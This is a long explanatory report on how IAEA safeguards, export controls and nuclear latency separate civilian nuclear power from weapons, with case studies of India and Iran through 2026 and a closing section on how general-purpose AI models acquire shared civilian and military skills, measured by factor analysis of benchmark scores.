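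At most reactors and fuel stores, inspectors can count the material as separate items, such as fuel assemblies. M should then be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a plant that processes gas, liquid or powder, M is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters. M can even be negative, as if the plant had gained uranium.

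Inspectors check the operator's figures independently by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation from some of them, and sending samples to laboratories for chemical analysis. They cannot measure everything, so they test enough items to have a set chance of finding a problem. For fresh reactor fuel, they might count every item and test enough of them to have a 50 percent chance of finding a gross defect.

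A state could try to hide a diversion by exaggerating the plant's losses, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant while inspectors were present. Seals and cameras make such tricks harder between visits. An intact seal on a container gives inspectors good reason to think that nobody has opened it since they last measured the contents. Camera images let them check whether anyone moved fuel when the operator reported no movement.

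At enrichment plants, inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloth swabs to collect tiny particles of uranium that escape from the equipment. A laboratory can then measure how enriched the particles are. Highly enriched particles in a plant declared to make only reactor fuel are strong evidence of undeclared work or of equipment contaminated elsewhere. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the nuclear engineer Marvin Miller's assessment that swabbing had dramatically improved the odds of catching undeclared work since 1995.

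Miller also pointed out that particles cannot reveal whether an operator is secretly making extra low-enriched uranium, because they look the same as those from declared production. At the time, inspectors could not verify a centrifuge plant's enrichment capacity, and the operator could feed in undeclared uranium after their monthly visit. The operator could then send the surplus to a hidden plant. Miller estimated that a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power, which would make it hard to find. Such a plant could make bomb material about three times faster from the surplus than from natural uranium.

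IAEA analysts evaluate the state as a whole. They combine inspection results with satellite images and other information to work out technically plausible routes the state could take to obtain enough metal for a weapon. One route might be to divert used fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden workshop. The analysts use this work to decide what inspectors should check and how often. They do not try to judge whether the government intends to take any of these routes.

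The cycle ends when the IAEA draws its annual conclusion about each state. The most favourable, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws it only for states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only if analysts have found no sign of diversion, undeclared production at declared plants, or hidden material and activities. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. States with the broader conclusion can qualify for less intensive inspections at some plants, because the IAEA is more confident that they have no secret plant for processing diverted material.

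### How much material, and how much warning

To plan inspections, the IAEA must decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how quickly inspectors should detect it. The amount is called the significant quantity, and it includes an allowance for material lost in making a weapon. The IAEA bases the time allowed for detection on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

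The 2022 glossary defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a bomb. An earlier edition, which Cochran quotes, defined it more strictly as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and stated that it should roughly match conversion time. It also set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity in states without the broader conclusion. The table combines those goals with the current values for significant quantity and conversion time.

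| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal in the earlier edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in fresh chemical compounds or fresh mixed-oxide fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
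| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

Critics have long argued that the quantities are too large. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. NRDC estimated that a state with advanced weapons technology could get a 1-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium. It estimated that a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, would take 3 kg with advanced technology and 6 kg with basic technology.

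The IAEA's 8 kg figure therefore looks more or less wrong depending on who is building the bomb. It is only a third too high for a first 20-kiloton bomb made with basic technology, before any allowance for losses, but eight times too high for a small weapon from an experienced designer. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg in its own planning.

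Moore points out that writers often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb, when it is a figure for planning inspections. Halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require roughly twice as many inspections, and the IAEA is chronically short of money, so any change is politically contentious. Moore concludes that if a state could divert enough for a weapon without detection under the current values, the system arguably has a gap that governments should acknowledge and keep under review.

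Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Further enrichment would turn it into about 79 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or three significant quantities. If HALEU becomes a common reactor fuel, a loss that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity in its planning could supply material for several weapons.

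### The limits of accounting at a reprocessing plant

Accounting works least well at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would contain 8,000 kg of plutonium at a concentration of 1 percent. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent in the material balance, a standard based on operating experience from the 1970s. One percent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

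The 80 kg is a standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the annual balance would be off by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three even if nobody had taken anything. Inspectors who sounded the alarm at every such discrepancy would soon lose credibility. Suppose they accept one false alarm in 20 years. They would then have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If a state diverts D kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm is

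P = Φ((D − 132) / 80)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For a diversion of 8 kg, P is 6 percent, barely more than the 5 percent chance of an alarm with no diversion at all. For 80 kg it is 26 percent. The state would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 95 percent.

Inspectors can detect smaller losses by closing balances more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed records up to date and makes them available to the IAEA almost immediately, so inspectors can close balances much more often than once a year. In an average month the plant would handle 667 kg of plutonium, and 1 percent of that is 6.7 kg. With the same alarm rule, inspectors would have about a one in three chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg in a single month, and a 95 percent chance of noticing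 the loss of 22 kg.

These monthly figures are optimistic. Some plutonium is always inside tanks and pipes, where the operator may have to estimate the amount. A faulty calibration can also bias every month's result in the same direction, so the errors add up over the year instead of cancelling out. A state could also take a little plutonium each month. Inspectors look for such slow losses by adding up successive balances, but this also increases the total uncertainty.

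Cameras, seals and process monitoring provide evidence that does not depend on measuring plutonium to within a fraction of a percent. Anyone removing plutonium has to take it out of a heavily shielded building with few exits, and inspectors can place cameras and radiation detectors at those exits. For process monitoring, instruments continuously record conditions such as the level and density of liquid in the tanks. An unexplained transfer may stand out in these records even when the amount of plutonium is too small to show up in the annual balance. An operator diverting plutonium would have to defeat several systems at once, although the chance of detection is hard to estimate.

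Cochran argues that, unless someone informed on it, a state could still divert one significant quantity undetected in about a month from a large reprocessing plant, or in about a year from a pilot plant that processed 80 tonnes of fuel a year. Cochran derives both estimates from accounting differences of 0.5 to 1 percent, so they are a more convincing criticism of accounting than of all the safeguards at a well-monitored plant.

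Cochran's argument about time is harder to answer, because the one-month goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium metal is longer than the seven to ten days a prepared state would need to make bomb parts. By Cochran's reckoning, Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb within nine days of receiving the metal, which supports that estimate. Cochran also reports that resistance from member states and a shortage of resources kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

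Even immediate detection would leave little time to respond. Cochran doubts that IAEA staff could write a report, and the board refer it to the UN Security Council, before a prepared state had finished its weapon. Better instruments cannot fix this, because the delay is diplomatic. Used fuel gives somewhat more warning, but researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that a state could build a crude reprocessing plant in four to six months and have 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after the plant started operating. If the state built the plant secretly before diverting any fuel, inspectors would lose most of those months of warning.

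The worst case assumes a state that has prepared everything else without being caught. Most states have not, and inspectors can look for hidden preparations under the Additional Protocol. But if a country already has separated plutonium, safeguards might reveal a diversion but are much less likely to prevent a bomb. This is a reason to limit the number of countries with reprocessing plants, as well as to inspect the existing plants.

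### Coverage and enforcement

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols in force. For 75 states, including Morocco for the first time, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61 states with both agreements, it could conclude this only for declared material. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports the same limited finding for 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol.

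Coverage has since grown slightly. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements, 138 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the agency gave the United Arab Emirates the broader conclusion for the fourth year in a row in its safeguards report for 2025.

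The IAEA draws no conclusion about some states with little or no nuclear material because they still use an early version of the "small quantities protocol", which exempts them from inspections and from providing an initial account of their material. The agency's board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and introduced a stricter version. Three NPT members without nuclear weapons had not brought a comprehensive agreement into force by the end of 2024, so the agency could draw no conclusion about them either.

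India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on specified plants, materials and equipment. Inspectors can report that these items remain in peaceful use, but the safeguards agreements do not cover the three countries' weapons programmes. The agreements are stricter than the NPT in one respect, because they forbid any military use of the listed items, not just use in nuclear explosives.

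Inspectors have no power to seize material or shut down a plant. If they find a violation or cannot do their work, the IAEA's board can declare the state non-compliant and report it to the Security Council. The board did this in September 2026 because Iran refused access to bombed nuclear sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Security Council action is unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, opposed the referral. The risk of early detection may also deter a state from trying to build a bomb, although the IAEA accepts that nobody can really measure this effect.

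The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has voluntarily offered some or all of its civilian plants and material for safeguards, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The five made these offers partly to reassure other countries, which worried that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

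## Where the nuclear separation has been crossed, and what was done about it

On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. Canada and India had made the deal in 1956, a year before the IAEA was founded, and it gave outsiders no right to inspect the reactor. Indian engineers extracted the plutonium at India's own reprocessing plant.

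Other governments learned from the explosion what India had done with the fuel. India called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise to Canada. The claim had some basis at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union were experimenting with nuclear explosives for excavation and gas extraction. But a nuclear device that can dig a canal can also be used as a weapon, so a promise of peaceful use that did not rule out explosions gave little protection.

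### The suppliers' rules

Canada had ended its nuclear cooperation with India by 1976. Seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Canada, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published common guidelines for nuclear exports in 1978. Buyers of the listed items must accept IAEA safeguards on them and promise not to use them in any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

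Under the NSG's 1978 guidelines, a country could still buy a reactor under safeguards while keeping its other plants closed to inspectors. That year, the United States began requiring buyers of its exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The NSG adopted the same condition in 1992 (Nicholas Miller, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, 2017).

American officials also tried to block particular sales or attach stricter safeguards to them. In the 1970s, suppliers proposed to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, with nuclear energy as the public justification each time. According to Miller, the United States wholly or partly succeeded in every case.

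Export controls are harder to apply to ordinary equipment. Hospitals break up kidney stones with a machine called a lithotripter, which needs a precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq, which was under a UN embargo that exempted medical equipment, bought several lithotripters and ordered 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany authorised the machines, but the spare parts never arrived, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. The size of the order made officials suspicious, though they could not have inferred the buyer's purpose from a single switch.

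### India's two lists

In July 2005, the United States and India announced that they would reopen nuclear trade. India had developed its civilian and military programmes together, so it first had to separate them. Under the plan it published in March 2006, India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under IAEA safeguards by 2014. The other eight and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, would stay outside safeguards. India would also decide for itself whether each future reactor was civilian. It promised to shut down the CIRUS research reactor and did so in 2010.

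India's separation plan defined a civilian facility as one that India had judged irrelevant to its strategic programme. A reactor that only generated electricity could stay off the civilian list because it stood inside a larger military complex. As a result, some reactors of the same design were listed as civilian and others were not. An inspector could verify that India kept to its lists, but could not have told from a reactor itself which list it belonged on.

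In September 2008, the NSG exempted India from the condition it had adopted in 1992. The group, which had formed because of India's test, thus allowed trade with India while eight Indian power reactors remained closed to inspectors. Canada's foreign minister had already agreed in September 2005 to open supply to any civilian nuclear facility in India, which the Carnegie Endowment (2006) condemned as a violation of the NPT.

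Critics of the deal also objected that imported uranium for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year. Its safeguarded reactors need 250 tonnes and its other power reactors need 150, so it is 100 tonnes short, and every tonne it uses for weapons reduces the electricity it can generate. If it imports the 250 tonnes for its safeguarded reactors, it can run all its power reactors and still have 150 tonnes left for making plutonium. Inspectors would account for all the imported uranium, because the country would not have diverted any.

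Supporters of the deal replied that India could have made the weapons anyway. A reactor run to produce weapon-grade plutonium needs only about 10 tonnes of natural uranium for one significant quantity, so a government willing to give up some electricity could have found enough uranium. They were probably right about India's capacity, but the objection remains because the imports still reduced the electricity India had to give up for each weapon.

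The American government had strategic reasons for accepting these terms. Fuhrmann interprets the deal as an attempt to strengthen India against China, and finds that nuclear suppliers generally favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Suppliers have also been more likely to help states that were pursuing nuclear weapons than states that were not, which suggests that they have often put strategic interests ahead of preventing proliferation.

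### Military uses that the rules allow

The separation can be crossed without breaking any rule. Submarine fuel can be exempted from safeguards, though for half a century no state used this exemption. Australia and Brazil are the first to negotiate the necessary arrangements with the IAEA.

Australia plans to obtain nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, which both use weapon-grade uranium in their naval reactors. Outside estimates put the fuel in one such submarine at several hundred kilograms, or more than ten significant quantities. Australia would receive the fuel in sealed units that last for the life of the vessel. It would have no plant to process this weapon-usable material, because it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the submarines. Brazil intends to use low-enriched uranium, which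 is not weapon-usable, but it would produce that fuel in its own enrichment plant.

Naval reactors are hard to inspect because navies keep the designs secret and the submarines at sea. A state could withdraw uranium for a submarine and leave the IAEA unable to measure it for years. A strict arrangement for Australia may reassure other countries, but it will also set a precedent for states that other governments trust less. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors, and South Korea obtained American support for nuclear-powered submarines in 2025.

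The United States also uses a civilian power station to supply its nuclear weapons. Modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of the explosion. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so the military has to keep replacing it. Since 2003, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, has placed rods containing lithium in a reactor at its Watts Bar plant. While the reactor generates electricity for sale, neutrons from the chain reaction turn some of the lithium into tritium. The NNSA then extracts the tritium at a separate site.

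Making tritium for American weapons at the Watts Bar power station is lawful, because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and the IAEA does not class tritium as nuclear material. But in *The International Security Implications of U.S. Domestic Nuclear Power Decisions* (2011), a paper for a federal commission, Scott Sagan criticised this work for blurring the line between civilian and military uses. He wanted the United States to keep a "bright line" between them, since it asks other countries to give up sensitive fuel plants. American restrictions on using foreign uranium for national security also apply to the reactor, so its fuel has to come from sources without peaceful-use conditions. France announced in 2024 that it would make tritium at its Civaux power station.

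### Nuclear latency and the statistical dispute

A country with reactors, trained engineers and perhaps an enrichment plant can be much closer to a bomb than a country without them, even if it has never considered building one. This capacity is called nuclear latency. Japan, with its reprocessing plant and stocks of plutonium, is the usual example. William Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, estimates that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so. He attributes the difference to agreements in which rivals and allies offer concessions to a state that might otherwise build the bomb.

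Political scientists disagree about whether latency makes a weapons programme more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) uses a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. The effect extended to help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or building research reactors.

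Fuhrmann's dissertation gives the size of an early version of this effect. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change a state's "hazard", roughly its chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year if it has not already done so. With everything else equal, the hazard for a state with N agreements is

h = h₀ × exp(0.106 × N)

where h₀ is the hazard for an otherwise identical state with no agreements. One more agreement multiplies the hazard by exp(0.106), which is 1.11, an increase of 11 percent. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase in its hazard at 88 percent by adding 11 percent eight times, although the increases compound in this model and come to about 130 percent.

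The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.054 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 24 percent per agreement. Other factors have much larger effects in the same model. A long-term military rival raises the hazard by 868 percent, and passing a threshold of industrial capacity raises it by 325 percent. Fuhrmann's explanation is that civilian help creates a body of experts and officials who make a weapon feasible and may come to favour it.

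Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues debated the article with Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010), published in the same journal. Miller (2017) counted power reactors instead of agreements, recording for each country and year from 1954 to 2000 whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme. The table gives the results, with the number of starts calculated from Miller's rates.

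| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25 percent | 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17 percent | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20 percent | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51 percent | 4 |

Miller found that countries with working reactors were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors were more than twice as likely as others to start one, but this result comes from only four cases. One is Iran, which began its weapons programme while its war with Iraq had halted its reactor project.

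Miller then ran nine regressions to allow for differences in wealth, industry, alliances and security threats. None showed a statistically significant effect of energy programmes, and seven of the nine estimates were negative. In the version with reactors under construction and controls for economic and industrial capacity, an energy programme raised the estimated odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Miller acknowledged that so few cases make any effect hard to detect. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect of power reactors but cannot exclude a moderate one.

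Among states that tried to build a bomb, those with energy programmes succeeded only slightly more often, at four of nine (44 percent) compared with three of eight (38 percent) for those without. These figures count North Korea as having no energy programme because it had no working power reactor. If its stated ambitions and a reactor project that stopped in 2003 count as a programme, the rates become 50 percent for states with programmes and about 29 percent for those without.

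Miller's explanation is that energy programmes make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Foreign companies, inspectors and intelligence agencies all have reasons to watch these programmes. In 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 52 percent of the time if it did not. But they overestimated it 48 percent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 15 percent if it did not, so overall they were not much more accurate about countries with energy programmes. The declassified documents may also be an unrepresentative sample.

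Outsiders can also withhold supplies that a country's energy programme needs. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common reactor type, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries that pursued weapons alongside an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for countries that pursued weapons without one.

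At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present thought they had to accept American demands, because the United States controlled the fuel for nuclear plants that would soon provide half of the island's electricity. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s. South Korea did the same, and Canada had threatened to deny it reactors if it built a reprocessing plant. Sweden had planned its energy programme partly as a source of plutonium for weapons, but came to depend on American technology and fuel. Fuel was only part of the pressure on these countries, since all three were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing its military protection.

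Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Such a country gains knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. A country with several large reactors has more knowledge but also more to lose. Fuhrmann's correlation may also arise partly because governments already thinking about weapons have a reason to seek civilian help.

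Advocates of nuclear power have gone further than Miller, citing the article as evidence that a country that adopts nuclear energy becomes less likely to seek weapons. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, objects that the article does not support this. The objection is fair, because a result statistically indistinguishable from zero does not show a protective effect.

Miller also lists France, India, Pakistan and South Africa as failures, because all four acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. France used the same reactors to generate electricity and to make plutonium for weapons. The other three used their energy programmes to justify building the fuel plants that later supplied material for their bombs. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but then put other foreign policy priorities ahead of the sanctions.

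A state can also avoid the scrutiny by having no nuclear energy programme. Separating the civilian fuel chain from weapons does little to stop a state that builds a different chain for weapons. Israel and North Korea built reactors and reprocessing plants in secret. In 1983, the CIA judged that Iraq's chances of getting a nuclear weapon by the 1990s depended critically on buying a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed and was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War ended its programme.

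### Iran from 2015 to 2026

Iran's nuclear programme began with American help, including a research reactor and weapon-grade fuel for it in the 1960s. By the 2000s Iran was enriching uranium, which it said was to make fuel for power stations. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. They added that its civilian enrichment was still giving it capabilities it could use for weapons if it decided to build them. Other countries therefore had to deal with Iran's potential to build weapons, whatever it intended at the time.

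The agreement that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015 limited that latency directly. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 percent and hold at most 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride gas. For ten years, it could enrich with at most 5,060 old-model centrifuges. A full 300 kg stock contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Iran also accepted the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol.

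The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and raised its enrichment to 20 percent and then 60 percent, a level no power reactor needs.

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, and Iran had already done nearly all the enrichment work needed to use it in weapons. Inspectors had watched the stock grow for four years. The accounting worked, in that governments knew roughly how much material Iran had and how enriched it was, but they could not agree on a response that would make Iran stop.

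Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that same day, and the United States joined the campaign on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, and ended most inspections. The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. In a confidential report in November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

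A second war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. By November, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Francois Murphy (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and was never the main concern.

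Iran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. In July 2026, the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said a law passed by parliament and the Supreme National Security Council required the restriction, according to The Sentinel's *Talk of IAEA inspectors’ access to bombed sites is false* (2026). In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, asked for an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. By late November, Eslami was ruling out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

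The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject these reasons. They accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran is right that safeguards agreements lack a wartime procedure. But that does not justify keeping the location of the Isfahan plant and the fate of the uranium secret indefinitely, because Iran could report both without letting anyone into a damaged building.

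In December, Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He also said that Iran's own experts could rebuild the damaged installations. Much of a country's nuclear latency lies in its engineers' knowledge, which can survive the bombing of its centrifuges.

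Other countries had lost safeguarded plants to attack before Iran did. Many of the programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards when other states targeted them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began the secret enrichment effort that the CIA missed. A government that expects an attack on its declared plants has less reason to declare new ones.

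### How well the separation has held

The separation has held much better than officials expected in the 1960s. In 1963, as Sagan recounts, American intelligence and defence officials listed eight countries that could have nuclear weapons within ten years: Australia, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden and West Germany. China and Israel acquired them in that time, and India tested its device in 1974. South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built any, although all but Australia later ran large nuclear power programmes. Sagan estimates that about 160 states never started a weapons programme and that 15 abandoned early ones.

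It is less clear how much credit the rules deserve. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Sagan quotes, sees treaties as effects of nonproliferation, not causes, since countries that want the bomb either stay out of the NPT or cheat. Sagan replies that this overlooks countries that once seemed likely to build weapons and no longer do, many of which gave up their programmes as they prepared to join the treaty. The treaty also gives inspectors the right to enter, and inspections have caught violations or suspicious work in Egypt, Iran, North Korea and South Korea. Betts is right that a treaty cannot stop a determined government, but many governments were undecided, and the likelihood of detection and the loss of fuel supplies could matter to them.

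The separation has been strongest where a country bought its fuel abroad, had no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and relied on an ally that did not want it to have nuclear weapons. It failed in India, which had its own uranium, a reprocessing plant, and a reactor that nobody could inspect. In Iran, a negotiated limit on enrichment kept its stock of enriched uranium small for about three years, until one of the parties withdrew. Other governments then had years of warning as the stock grew, but did not agree on what to do.

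Some of these supports are weakening. In a policy brief on the 2017 article (Belfer Center, 2017), Miller warned that the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves the United States less able to use trade to enforce nonproliferation. A later Belfer Center task force report concludes that the risk of more states seeking nuclear weapons is rising as the means of managing it weaken. It lists as one cause uncertainty about American security commitments, which helped persuade Taiwan and South Korea to stop.

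## Why one AI model serves civilian and coercive purposes

A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad does not need the plants that make bomb material. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no comparable step to leave out, because the training that makes the model useful to a law firm or a hospital also produces most of the skills that a hacker or a secret police force would want from it.

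### How training produces shared skills

Pre-training a language model is one exercise repeated an enormous number of times. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

Here wₜ is the token that came next, w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ is all the model's weights. The loss falls when the model gives wₜ a higher probability. The sum runs over contracts, novels, medical papers, computer code, military history and whatever else the developer has collected, and the model has to predict all of it with the same weights.

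A network of limited size does better if it reuses what it has learned. Knowing how programs handle memory helps predict the next line of code in both a payroll system and a web browser, so training favours weights that capture the general pattern. The same applies to following an argument, putting tasks in order and judging what an image shows.

Once training ends, the weights θ stay fixed, and the model samples its answer y to a request x from the distribution p(y | x; θ). When a user switches from checking their own software to probing somebody else's, only x changes.

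A general-purpose AI model uses many of the same skills for civilian and military tasks, and no separate block of its weights holds "military" ability. Planning an air strike and planning deliveries after a flood both involve reading maps, estimating distances, putting tasks in order and sharing out scarce supplies. Comparing two satellite photographs can show an insurer which roofs a storm tore off, or an air force which buildings its bombs hit. Models also contain some narrow knowledge with few civilian uses, such as how to make a particular nerve agent, and developers may be able to keep that out. The broad skills are harder for developers to give up because civilian customers pay for them.

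### The common factor in benchmark scores

If tasks draw on shared skills, a model that does well on one test should usually do well on others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. In its simplest form, the standardised score of model i on benchmark j is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. The more the benchmarks correlate, the more of the variation a single factor can explain. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the largest component explains a share of (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For 15 benchmarks that correlate at 0.73, this is 75 percent. For 15 unrelated benchmarks it is 7 percent.

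A correlation of 0.73 is realistic. It is the median rank correlation that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found between the benchmarks it compared. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Several analyses calculate the common factor directly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies the same technique to models released between 2019 and 2025. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) examines a large table of model responses called WILD. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses principal axis factoring,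 which focuses on the variation benchmarks share.

| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023; models with at least eight scores | About half |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | Almost 70 percent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models on 10 benchmarks | 75 percent |
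| Krakauer | 19 models on 5 benchmarks | 90 percent |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the general factor in human intelligence tests at 40 to 60 percent. The 90 percent figure for AI is based on very few benchmarks, and the broader benchmark collections give lower shares.

There are exceptions to the pattern. Krakauer found almost no correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI found a weaker second component, on which models score higher if they are better at using software tools and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the group named it "Claudiness". The WILD analysis found up to three significant factors.

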